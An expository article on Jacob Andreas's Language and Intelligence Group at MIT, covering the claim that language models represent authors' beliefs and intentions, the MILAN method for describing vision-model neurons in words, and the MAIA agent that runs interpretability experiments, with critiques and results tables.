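# Jacob Andreas's Language and Intelligence Group at MIT

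## The group and its claim that language models represent authors' beliefs and goals

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist, leads the Language and Intelligence Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Its members study how neural networks come to use language, what the networks represent internally, and how language can help people understand them. Andreas took his doctorate at Berkeley and has led the group since joining MIT in 2019. He became an associate professor with tenure on July 1, 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* (2026).

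The group describes three aims in MIT CSAIL's *Jacob Andreas*. It wants to build models that learn language more as people do, from modest amounts of text and plenty of social and physical context. It also wants to teach machines through language, much as people learn baking from a recipe, and to describe in plain words what neural networks do, since their workings are otherwise hard to inspect. The group has been interested in explanation since it began. The abstract of a talk Andreas gave in May 2019, NC State ECE's *Learning from Language* (2019), already lists language as a tool for understanding what networks represent. The publications in MIT CSAIL's *Papers* cover a much wider range of topics, including sperm whale calls, the board game Diplomacy, robot planning and learning word meanings from pictures. In *Learning the language of machine learning*, a profile from November 2026, Zewe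 (2026) quotes Andreas as hoping to train models to describe themselves accurately.

### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The network converts its input into long lists of numbers, called representations, and uses them to compute its prediction. Each unit in the network is called a neuron, and its activation is a number that varies with the input. Researchers call a property of the input a feature if a neuron's activation rises and falls with it.

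A probe is a small classifier that predicts a given piece of information from a network's representations. Researchers train it on many representations labeled with the right answers, leaving the network unchanged, and then test it on new ones. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change an input or an internal value and see whether the output changes.

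### The argument of 2022

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models can learn something about why people write, even though they are trained only on the resulting text. Some linguists had concluded that this was impossible. The paper's inference claim is that, when predicting the next word, models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent (the writer or speaker) who produced the text. Its causal claim is that these representations shape what the model generates, much as a writer's state of mind shapes what the writer says.

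In one of his examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and then explained why this was wrong.

Behind the claims stands an account of how text arises, which Andreas took from the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model. An agent has beliefs B about the current state of the world and desires D, which rank possible future states. From these the agent forms an intention I, and if the intention is to communicate something, the agent acts on it with an utterance U. Andreas writes the making of a body of text as three random draws:

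(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The training data contain only utterances (U), and a language model is a smoothed version of the distribution p(U). But writers' beliefs, desires and intentions (B, D and I) affect what they write, so a model has to detect those effects to predict text well. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model must estimate what else a person with that belief would say. Andreas concedes that this account is simplified, because people also write out of emotion or with no particular intention, and programs produce some of the text on the web.

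### The toy encyclopedia

Andreas first tested the idea in a small artificial setting that he could control completely. In it, three types of author write equal shares of an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists propositions that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without labelling the articles by author type.

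When he then sampled articles from the network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% could only have come from an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the data. A linear probe on the network's representation at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy, which may be the highest accuracy possible. If the two sets of beliefs are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, one O-type article in sixteen will open with five propositions from the same set and look like an A- or B-type article. Since O-type articles make up a third of the total, even a perfect reader would misjudge about 2% of all articles.

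To test the causal claim, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average representation of A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

Andreas says that this network as a whole has no coherent set of beliefs, because it contradicts itself from one sample to the next. It can only be put into a state in which it writes as a particular believer would. He extends the point to real models, arguing that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model to hold one belief about a given proposition. Beliefs exist only for the individual authors that it models in context.

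The experiment shows that prediction alone can produce a usable variable for "who is writing". It cannot show that the variable represents a mind, because an author in this world is only a list of permitted sentences, so "A-type author" and "A-type article" mean the same thing. Andreas grants that real authors do not recite random facts, so he turns to real text.

### Three cases from real models

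**Intentions.** Product reviews resemble the toy encyclopedia in that reviewers contradict one another but each review is mostly consistent. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time and without the star ratings. They then fitted classifiers to its representations and found that a simple threshold on one unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing that unit at +1 or −1 during generation produced favourable or hostile reviews.

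Andreas interprets the unit as representing the reviewer's intention to praise or to complain, though he cautions that many of the generated reviews were poor, with plain errors of syntax. The original results are also consistent with a unit that tracks only how positive the current passage sounds. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment, which rises and falls within a review, and with the unit fixed to negative the network still wrote lines such as "Great little item." Fixing the unit does affect the tone of the text, but treating that tone as evidence of the author's purpose is an interpretation.

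The second case, on beliefs, comes from the group itself. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested two pretrained models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. Alchemy passages list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, mix or drain them. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms in a text adventure. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the current state of each beaker or object from the models' representations of the words that mention it, including changes that the text implied without stating.

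For T5, the probe got every fact right for 96.9% of the entities in TextWorld and 75.5% of those in Alchemy. Guessing each object's most common state, without a language model, scores 81.8% in TextWorld. In Alchemy, the best simple guess, that a beaker's contents never change, scores 62.7%. The probe recovered complete situations much less often, 53.8% of them in TextWorld and 14.3% in Alchemy.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raises the standard objection to such results, that a model need not use the information a probe can extract from it, but Li and colleagues had gone further than probing. They took the representation of the second beaker from a passage that empties it and transplanted it into the representation of a passage that empties the first. The result implied that both beakers were empty and corresponded to no text the model had processed.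 After the transplant, the share of continuations consistent with two empty beakers rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART. So the models do use the information, though less reliably than Andreas later suggested. He wrote in 2022 that they never gave instructions to pour out a beaker edited to be empty, but by Li and colleagues' count, 15.5% of T5's continuations and 35.2% of BART's still conflicted with the edit.

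He does list other failures. Two studies had found that models lose track of which entities exist when a text contains negation or distracting material. It is also unclear whose beliefs the probe detects. In Alchemy, the passage determines the contents of every beaker, so the author's beliefs always match what is true in the story. The experiment is good evidence that models represent the situation a text describes, but testing whether they represent the author's beliefs would require a text whose author is wrong about that situation.

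**Desires.** To argue that language models represent authors' goals, Andreas used results from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of truthfulness. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered the questions after different opening texts, including a "helpful" one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith and a "harmful" one that contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither gave away any answers. Andreas reports that truthful answers rose from roughly 38% with the default prompt to 58% with the helpful one, and takes this as a sign that the model can simulate an author who wants to inform.

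The full results for the largest GPT-3 model differ from his summary at the baseline, and they include a second measure that he leaves out:

| Prompt | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Lin and colleagues count an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Of the 38 points that the helpful prompt gained, about 34 came from empty answers like this and only 3 from informative true answers. The prompt made GPT-3 more cautious but hardly more informative. Greater caution is still a change in the model's apparent goal, and it was not an artefact of how the questions were chosen. Lin and colleagues had filtered 437 of the questions against this model with its default prompt, which lowers the baseline, but the average truth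 score also rose on the unfiltered questions, from 0.28 to 0.60. Nobody probed the model's internals for a desire or edited one, and this is the weakest of the three cases as support for the inference claim.

### How a model keeps track of a changing world

The beaker experiment did not show how a network arrives at the state it represents. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested the obvious guess, that networks simulate events one by one. They used a simple problem in which the model is given a row of objects and a series of reshuffles and must name the final order. A large class of other tracking problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into this one when it has five or more objects.

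The researchers trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of 100 reshuffles of three or five objects. For each of several possible algorithms, they predicted what a probe and an intervention would find at each layer. In the intervention, called activation patching, they ran the model on a sequence with an altered first step, copied in representations from the unaltered run, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the original answer.

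The models learned one of two methods. In the associative method, the network combines neighbouring reshuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, doubling the span with each layer, so seven doublings cover 100 steps. In the parity method, the network first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the right one among the rest by combining reshuffles in a similar way. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and changing only the order of the training examples could change the result. Models that learned the associative method generally did better on long sequences, but in both groups accuracy fell steeply beyond a certain length, usually near the length seen in training.

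Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. This matters for the 2022 argument because an agent in Bratman's sense revises its beliefs with each new observation. These networks reach the right state at every point without deriving it from the previous state, so they have something that functions as a belief about the current situation but forms quite differently. Li and colleagues leave open whether models handle ordinary stories in the same way, and add that their tests can rule out an algorithm but cannot prove that a model runs it.

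### Can text alone teach intent?

The best-known defence of the view that Andreas set out to answer is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the communicative intent behind it, where the intent concerns something outside language. In the thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by cable, and a brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. The octopus can keep up small talk, but it fails when an islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult or begs for help against a bear, because it has never connected "coconut" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help, because the text does not contain that connection.

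Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Andreas's claim requires only a variable inside the model that relates to the generated text as an intention relates to speech. Bender and Koller ask for a link to real objects, such as the coconuts in their example, and none of Andreas's cases supplies one. In the beaker study, the researchers themselves linked the representations to beakers, through the labels they used to train the probe. Bender and Koller also accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, and that term could cover much of what Andreas describes.

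The evidence does count against their claim that reconstructing communicative intents from forms alone is hopeless. The toy network recovered its authors' types from form alone, about as well as the data permitted, and the review network learned to distinguish praise from complaint without any ratings. These intents are very simple, but the results show that text preserves some of the structure of intent and that a network can recover it by learning to predict text.

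The success of current chatbots is only limited evidence against Bender and Koller's argument. Asked about a bear and some sticks in 2019, GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's systems give usable advice, but their developers also train them on human ratings and often on images, and the argument exempts systems with such additional signals.

### What has changed since 2022

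Andreas argued that a model as a whole has no beliefs, because many people wrote its training text. Developers now add a further stage of training, in which examples and ratings all favour one character, a helpful assistant. This weakens his argument, because the assistant gives much the same answers from one conversation to the next, whereas the toy network was inconsistent.

One possibility is that the added training works like a permanent prompt. It sets which author the model simulates by default, but the model can still simulate others. An early result reported by Lin and colleagues fits this. The AI company Anthropic had trained a model to behave as if it were always given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. With this training, scores on TruthfulQA rose with size among the largest versions. Without it, larger versions did worse, as in the original GPT-3. The other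 possibility is that enough training of this kind gives the network lasting beliefs that it uses whichever character it is writing. Telling these possibilities apart would require checking whether the same internal representation of a fact drives the output both when the model writes as the assistant and when it writes as somebody else. Even for the assistant alone, the answer may not be simple, because probe results sometimes differ from a model's stated answers. The GPT-3 version used for the story of Pat in the 2022 paper had already been trained to follow instructions, so it is not a pure case of a model without added training.

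Developers have largely overcome two of the limits Andreas named. He worried that a context of a few thousand tokens could not hold an agent's full state of mind, but leading models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some a million or more. He also pointed out that a network of fixed depth performs a fixed amount of computation per token, while planning can take any amount. Writing out intermediate steps was already a known remedy in 2022, but it used up scarce context. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length in text before they answer, and longer contexts leave room for that reasoning.

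Andreas's remaining worry was that a model has to discover beliefs and goals in text that nobody has labelled with them. Decades of work on inferring grammar from raw sentences had shown how easily such learning settles on the wrong hidden variables. He suggested annotating even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. Assistant training supplies something like this for a single character, but for the many other authors in the data, a model must still work out who is writing and why from the text alone.

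## MILAN: describing the neurons of vision models in words

A probe finds only the information that researchers decide to look for, such as the contents of a beaker. To find out what else a network has learned, they can start from a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most and work out what these have in common. This is easiest in vision models, because a person can see what a row of pictures shows at a glance. But a single network may have thousands of neurons, so researchers have tried to automate the process.

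### Labels from a fixed list

An early method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), came from other researchers at CSAIL. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image areas where its activation was among the highest 0.5% and compared these with the areas showing each concept. They scored the overlap by intersection over union, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. The best-scoring concept became the neuron's label, and any score above 0.04 counted as a match. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from the collection, however clear that concept is to a person.

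In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas kept the list but joined its concepts into logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. In a network that recognises scenes, the older method labelled one neuron "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields scored 0.17, so the neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer, longer formulas raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a small overlap. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated concepts.

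The formulas also helped the researchers predict mistakes. One neuron that counted towards the scene "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake.

But the formulas could use only the concepts on the list. The best three-concept formula for one neuron was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures all show vertical rails, which the collection had no label for.

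### How MILAN writes a description

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with ordinary language. Andreas is one of the paper's authors. Their method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), first collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. On each image a mask picks out the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. These masked images form the exemplar set, E. MILAN then looks for the description d with the highest score:

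score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term, p(d | E), is the probability that a person who looked at the masked regions would describe them as d. An image-captioning network, adapted to take in 15 masked images at once, estimates this probability. The second term, p(d), is the probability that a person would use that description regardless of the neuron. A small language model trained only on the text of the descriptions estimates this one. Subtracting the second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything.

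Without the factor of 0.2, the score would be the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once one has seen the images. Hernandez and colleagues reduced the penalty because at full strength it also discourages common words such as "the", and the descriptions stop reading like English. The captioning network proposes up to 50 likely descriptions, and MILAN uses the formula to rank only those.

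As an invented example, suppose a neuron responds to grass only when animals are nearby. The description "animals" has log-probabilities of −2 given the images and −3 in general, so it scores −2 + 0.6 = −1.4. "Grass near animals" is a little less likely given the images, at −3, but much rarer in general, at −9, so it scores −3 + 1.8 = −1.2, and MILAN chooses it. A plain captioning system, which uses only the first term, would choose "animals".

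Both models needed examples of people describing neurons. Hernandez and colleagues took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, including image classifiers, image generators and a model trained without labels. They showed each neuron's masked images to three paid annotators and asked each for one sentence on what the highlighted regions contained. The resulting 60,000 descriptions form the MILANNOTATIONS dataset.

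### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, the researchers trained it on six of the seven models and compared its descriptions of the remaining one with the annotators' descriptions. They measured agreement with a standard metric from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues' *BERTScore* (2019). The metric uses a language model's representations of words to match each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities in both directions. A description can therefore score well without using the annotator's exact words.

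| Network and training images | Compositional explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN | Annotators with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN scored highest on all four networks, and the penalty for generic descriptions helped each time. The compositional explanations' near-zero scores are probably a poor measure of their accuracy, since a string of concepts joined by OR looks nothing like a sentence, even if it picks out the right images.

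MILAN's scores also call for caution, because the last column shows that the annotators agreed with MILAN more than with one another. A model trained on thousands of descriptions can learn the most typical wording, and MILAN's descriptions were plainer than the annotators', averaging 2.7 words against 4.5 and using about 1,000 different words against 4,600. Its errors included "noodle dishes" for a neuron whose images showed animals, food and musical instruments, and "similar color patterns" for one that an annotator had described as "sea life". Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and argue that the real test is whether the descriptions help people do something.

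### Three uses

They first used the descriptions to study which kinds of neuron matter most to a classifier. They did this by ablation, which means setting a neuron's activation to zero and measuring how well the network does without it. They described every neuron in an 18-layer network, ranked the neurons by some property of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives, and removed them 2% at a time. Compared with random removal, accuracy fell faster when they began with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they began with neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". Position may explain part of the difference, because neurons described with adjectives are most common in the early layers, on which all later layers depend, while the mixed ones are more common in late layers.

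The second use was to audit models trained on a version of the ImageNet photo collection whose makers had blurred every face to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", and inspected the neurons they found. They counted 213 face-selective neurons in models trained on the ordinary photos and 142 in models of the same designs trained on the blurred ones. Blurring reduced the number by a third, but the models trained on blurred photos still developed neurons that respond to clear faces, and some of these appeared to prefer female or Asian faces. Inspecting the neurons guarded against wrong descriptions, but the search would have missed any face neuron that MILAN described in other words.

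For the third, the researchers trained a classifier to have a known flaw. Its training pictures showed ten kinds of object, and half had the correct name printed in the corner, so it learned to rely on the text. On test pictures with a random name in the corner, usually a wrong one, it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers deleted these one by one, starting with those whose removal hurt performance on ordinary pictures least. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the misleading text.

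They had used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting neurons, which someone repairing a real system often could not do. With a stopping rule based only on ordinary pictures, they would have deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points of accuracy. When they ignored the descriptions and deleted neurons of all kinds, ranked by harm in the same way, accuracy rose by less than one point. This comparison is the best evidence for MILAN because it shows that the descriptions carried information about how the neurons affect the network's answers.

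### What the most activating images leave out

Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy". They warn that the annotations may contain errors, that the captioning network may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images, and that explanations based on top examples have known shortcomings. For the last point they cite a study of the language model BERT.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated a given neuron in four collections of text. One neuron's top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each collection on its own suggested a clear account of what the neuron responded to, but across all four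 the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

They also tried random directions in BERT's representations, which correspond to no neuron. Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of these, against 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. People will usually see a theme in the top examples for almost any direction in such a network. Vision models may be less prone to this. When Bau and colleagues mixed the neurons of one vision layer into random combinations, the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%, which suggests that individual neurons there are special in some way.

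Even if the top images share a real theme, they cover only a neuron's strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) raise this objection to Mu and Andreas's formulas as well, and fit a separate formula to each of several ranges of activation.

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested neuron descriptions directly by giving each one to an image generator and checking whether the resulting pictures activated the neuron more than ordinary photos did. Their main score is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photo, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For output neurons with known labels, the correct labels scored 0.98 or more. On six networks, with 50 neurons from each, MILAN's averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. Two later methods, CLIP-Dissect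 and INVERT, scored higher, between 0.73 and 0.96. Both chose their labels from lists, which in CLIP-Dissect's case had over 20,000 entries, while MILAN wrote its descriptions freely.

The test puts MILAN at some disadvantage because MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas", which an image generator cannot easily draw. Kopf and colleagues accept that this probably lowered its scores a good deal, but add that a description ought to be understandable in the first place. The low scores do not contradict the experiment with misleading text. The descriptions in that experiment only had to be right often enough to pick out a useful group of neurons, whereas CoSy grades them one at a time. MILAN alone is not a reliable guide to what one particular neuron does.

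### From images to language models

Researchers soon applied the same approach to language models, with passages of text in place of images. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presented labels that GPT-4 had written for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. To score a label, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real values. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

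Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these top labels, of which they counted about 1,700. The neurons activated on only 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only half of the inputs that activated the neurons. The labels had scored highly despite these errors because each score was based on ten passages, five top examples and five random ones. If a neuron responds to "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001", the error shows up only when a passage contains "2001", which is rare.

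They then tested how the neurons affect GPT-2's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 continues with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, changing the neurons with the most relevant labels had about as much effect as changing neurons picked at random. The labels were OpenAI's, not MILAN's, and Huang and colleagues name the MILAN paper as one of the few that tested its labels by removing neurons.

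Huang and colleagues also object to writing the labels in natural language. If a label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it is unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Mu and Andreas's formulas do not have this problem, and Huang and colleagues suggest returning to something similarly exact, such as a programming language.

Another remedy is to describe a neuron's effects along with its inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a direction in a language model's representations that is active in sentences about business competition and makes the word "war" more likely. A reader would need both facts to think of "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on the words that a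 neuron or direction promotes. Input-based descriptions were better at predicting what activates it, output-based descriptions were better at predicting what happens when it is amplified, and combinations generally did best. In a sample of 100 cases where both descriptions had passed their tests, the two were similar in 41% and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, one added to the other or generalised it.

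Newer methods address much of this criticism. *DECODE* (2026) draws examples from four levels of activation and checks labels against text that does not activate the unit, and *ADAG* (2026) has a language model describe a neuron's inputs and outputs separately. For vision models, *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels over several rounds and scores each by how strongly the neuron responds to it. The group had already moved from describing a fixed set of images to running new experiments on each neuron, using an agent called MAIA, which it compared with MILAN.

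## MAIA: an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments

MILAN can describe only the images it receives. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, you can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to the dog, the grass or the combination. A researcher could test this by making a picture of a dog on sand and measuring the neuron's activation. An interpretability agent automates this work. It is a language model that forms a hypothesis about part of another network, uses tools to run an experiment and revises the hypothesis based on the result.

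### FIND: practice on functions with known answers

Before trying agents on real networks, researchers at CSAIL, including Andreas, tested them on functions the researchers had written themselves, so that they knew the right answers. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) contains more than 2,000 of these functions. Some are numerical formulas, a few with added noise or an interval of corrupted values, and some are operations on text, such as reversing a word. Others imitate parts of a language model by scoring how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, or by giving the capital of any country outside Asia. The agent can only enter inputs and read the outputs, without seeing the code.

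In one run the hidden concept was road transport. The agent, built on GPT-4, first tried six everyday words, and only "car" scored highly, at 0.98. "Bicycle" then scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost nothing, so the agent tested more vehicles. "Bus" and "motorcycle" scored above 0.95, "scooter" 0.54, "train" 0.13, and "boat" and "helicopter" close to zero. The agent concluded that the function picks out ground transportation vehicles, which is nearly right but wrongly includes trains, whose low score it had already seen. In another run it misread its data, reporting that the outputs fell between −6 and 0 when they fell sharply between about 5 and 8.

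The researchers graded each description in words by giving it to a second language model with three examples and checking whether the model could pick the one that came from the function. For numerical functions, they ran the code that the agent had written to reproduce the function and compared the outputs. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

The agent also did worse than a simpler method on one important task, identifying hidden concepts. Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten fixed examples for each function, as in MILAN, and did not let it run experiments. This method succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 56% for the agent. When the agent chose its own inputs, it tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a concept as narrow as arachnids, whereas two of the ten fixed examples always related to the answer. Giving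 the agent the examples and then letting it experiment worked no better than the examples alone on hidden concepts, but it raised the success rate on factual relations, such as countries and capitals, from 74% to 92%.

### A MAIA run, step by step

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, applies the idea to vision models. Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann led the project, a collaboration between Andreas's group and that of Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher at CSAIL. Rott Shaham describes the goal as an "AI researcher" that can run interpretability experiments autonomously (MIT CSAIL, *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*). Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built MAIA on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024).

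A user asks MAIA what activates a particular neuron in a particular layer. MAIA also receives a manual of the functions it can call, and it responds by writing a short Python program, which the system runs. The first program usually fetches the 15 ImageNet photos that activate the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted. MAIA then lists several hypotheses. For a neuron that may respond to bow ties, a concept from one of the paper's examples, these might be bow ties, collars and formal clothes.

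The next program tests these explanations. MAIA can have an image generator draw a bow tie on a pet and on a child, and have an image editor replace a bow tie with a plain shirt. The program passes the pictures to the neuron and returns its activations. If the activation stays high for the pet and drops for the plain shirt, formal clothes become a less likely explanation and bow ties a more likely one. MAIA revises its list and keeps writing programs until it is confident enough to give a description and a short label.

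MAIA can also use a separate copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions. This copy has no record of the earlier experiments, so MAIA's current hypothesis does not influence the description. Another tool lets MAIA log its results, and only logged results remain available for later steps.

Editing a picture is a causal intervention on the input, so it shows what makes the neuron respond. Ablating the neuron would show what it contributes to the network's answer, which editing the picture does not.

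### Testing the descriptions

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, a standard image classifier; DINO, trained without labels; and CLIP, trained to match images with text. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of the units, typically running seven rounds of experiments per unit.

The main test measures how well a description predicts the neuron's response to new images. For each description, a language model wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. The researchers pooled the prompts written for the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the human experts. A second language model, given one description at a time, then chose the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers used an image generator to turn the prompts into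 pictures and measured the neuron's activations. Pooling makes the test harder for incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its description mentions only trains, the second model may choose another method's dog prompt as one of the seven worst fits, even though the resulting picture would activate the neuron.

In a second test, people recruited online read a description and tried to pick which of four sets of real photos strongly activated the neuron. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

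| Vision model | Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Average activation on matching images | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | Average activation on matching images | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | Average activation on matching images | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| ResNet-152 | People choosing the right photos | 66.0% | – | 78.5% | 85.5% |
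| DINO | People choosing the right photos | 48.0% | – | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | People choosing the right photos | 57.2% | – | 65.2% | 69.6% |

MAIA beat MILAN in every row. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, was large only for DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA is often on a par with the experts, which is consistent with the activation results for DINO and CLIP. But people found the experts' descriptions more useful for all three models, by 14 percentage points for DINO.

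Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the researchers also built 85 synthetic ones using an object detector. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two competing descriptions, and chose the closer description. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. The synthetic neurons are easier to describe than many real ones, because the detector cannot reproduce a neuron that responds to edges, or to the spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle wheels.

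### Removing a misleading feature

Hernandez and colleagues had used MILAN to find neurons that relied on misleading text. The MAIA team set a similar task with a classifier of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle. The classifier scored 0.731 on test pictures in which these pairings changed.

The researchers used a standard statistical method to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer. MAIA then experimented on each and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of the setting. A new final classifier, trained on those 22 neurons with the same unbalanced pictures, raised accuracy to 0.837.

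Part of that gain came before MAIA started, since the 50 neurons alone scored 0.779. Cutting them to 22 by the same statistical method lowered the score to 0.757, so using fewer neurons did not explain the gain. Keeping the 23 neurons whose MILAN descriptions mentioned dogs gave 0.786. The researchers also had GPT-4V, the model inside MAIA, describe the same top images without running experiments. The selection based on those descriptions scored 0.690, which suggests that MAIA's advantage came from its experiments and not just from a stronger model. A statistical selection of 22 neurons that used a small set of balanced pictures scored 0.865, higher than MAIA's selection. MAIA is therefore most useful when researchers don't have such pictures, perhaps because they don't yet know what the misleading feature is.

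### Where MAIA goes wrong

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision, chiefly because it draws conclusions from small samples and is prone to confirmation bias. In one run, it generated a single underwater image that activated the neuron more than any of the real photos had, then stopped and gave a description that fitted that image. The instructions may encourage this mistake by telling MAIA to update its hypotheses only when new images produce higher activations than earlier ones. MAIA should also revise a hypothesis when an image that ought to activate the neuron produces a weak response.

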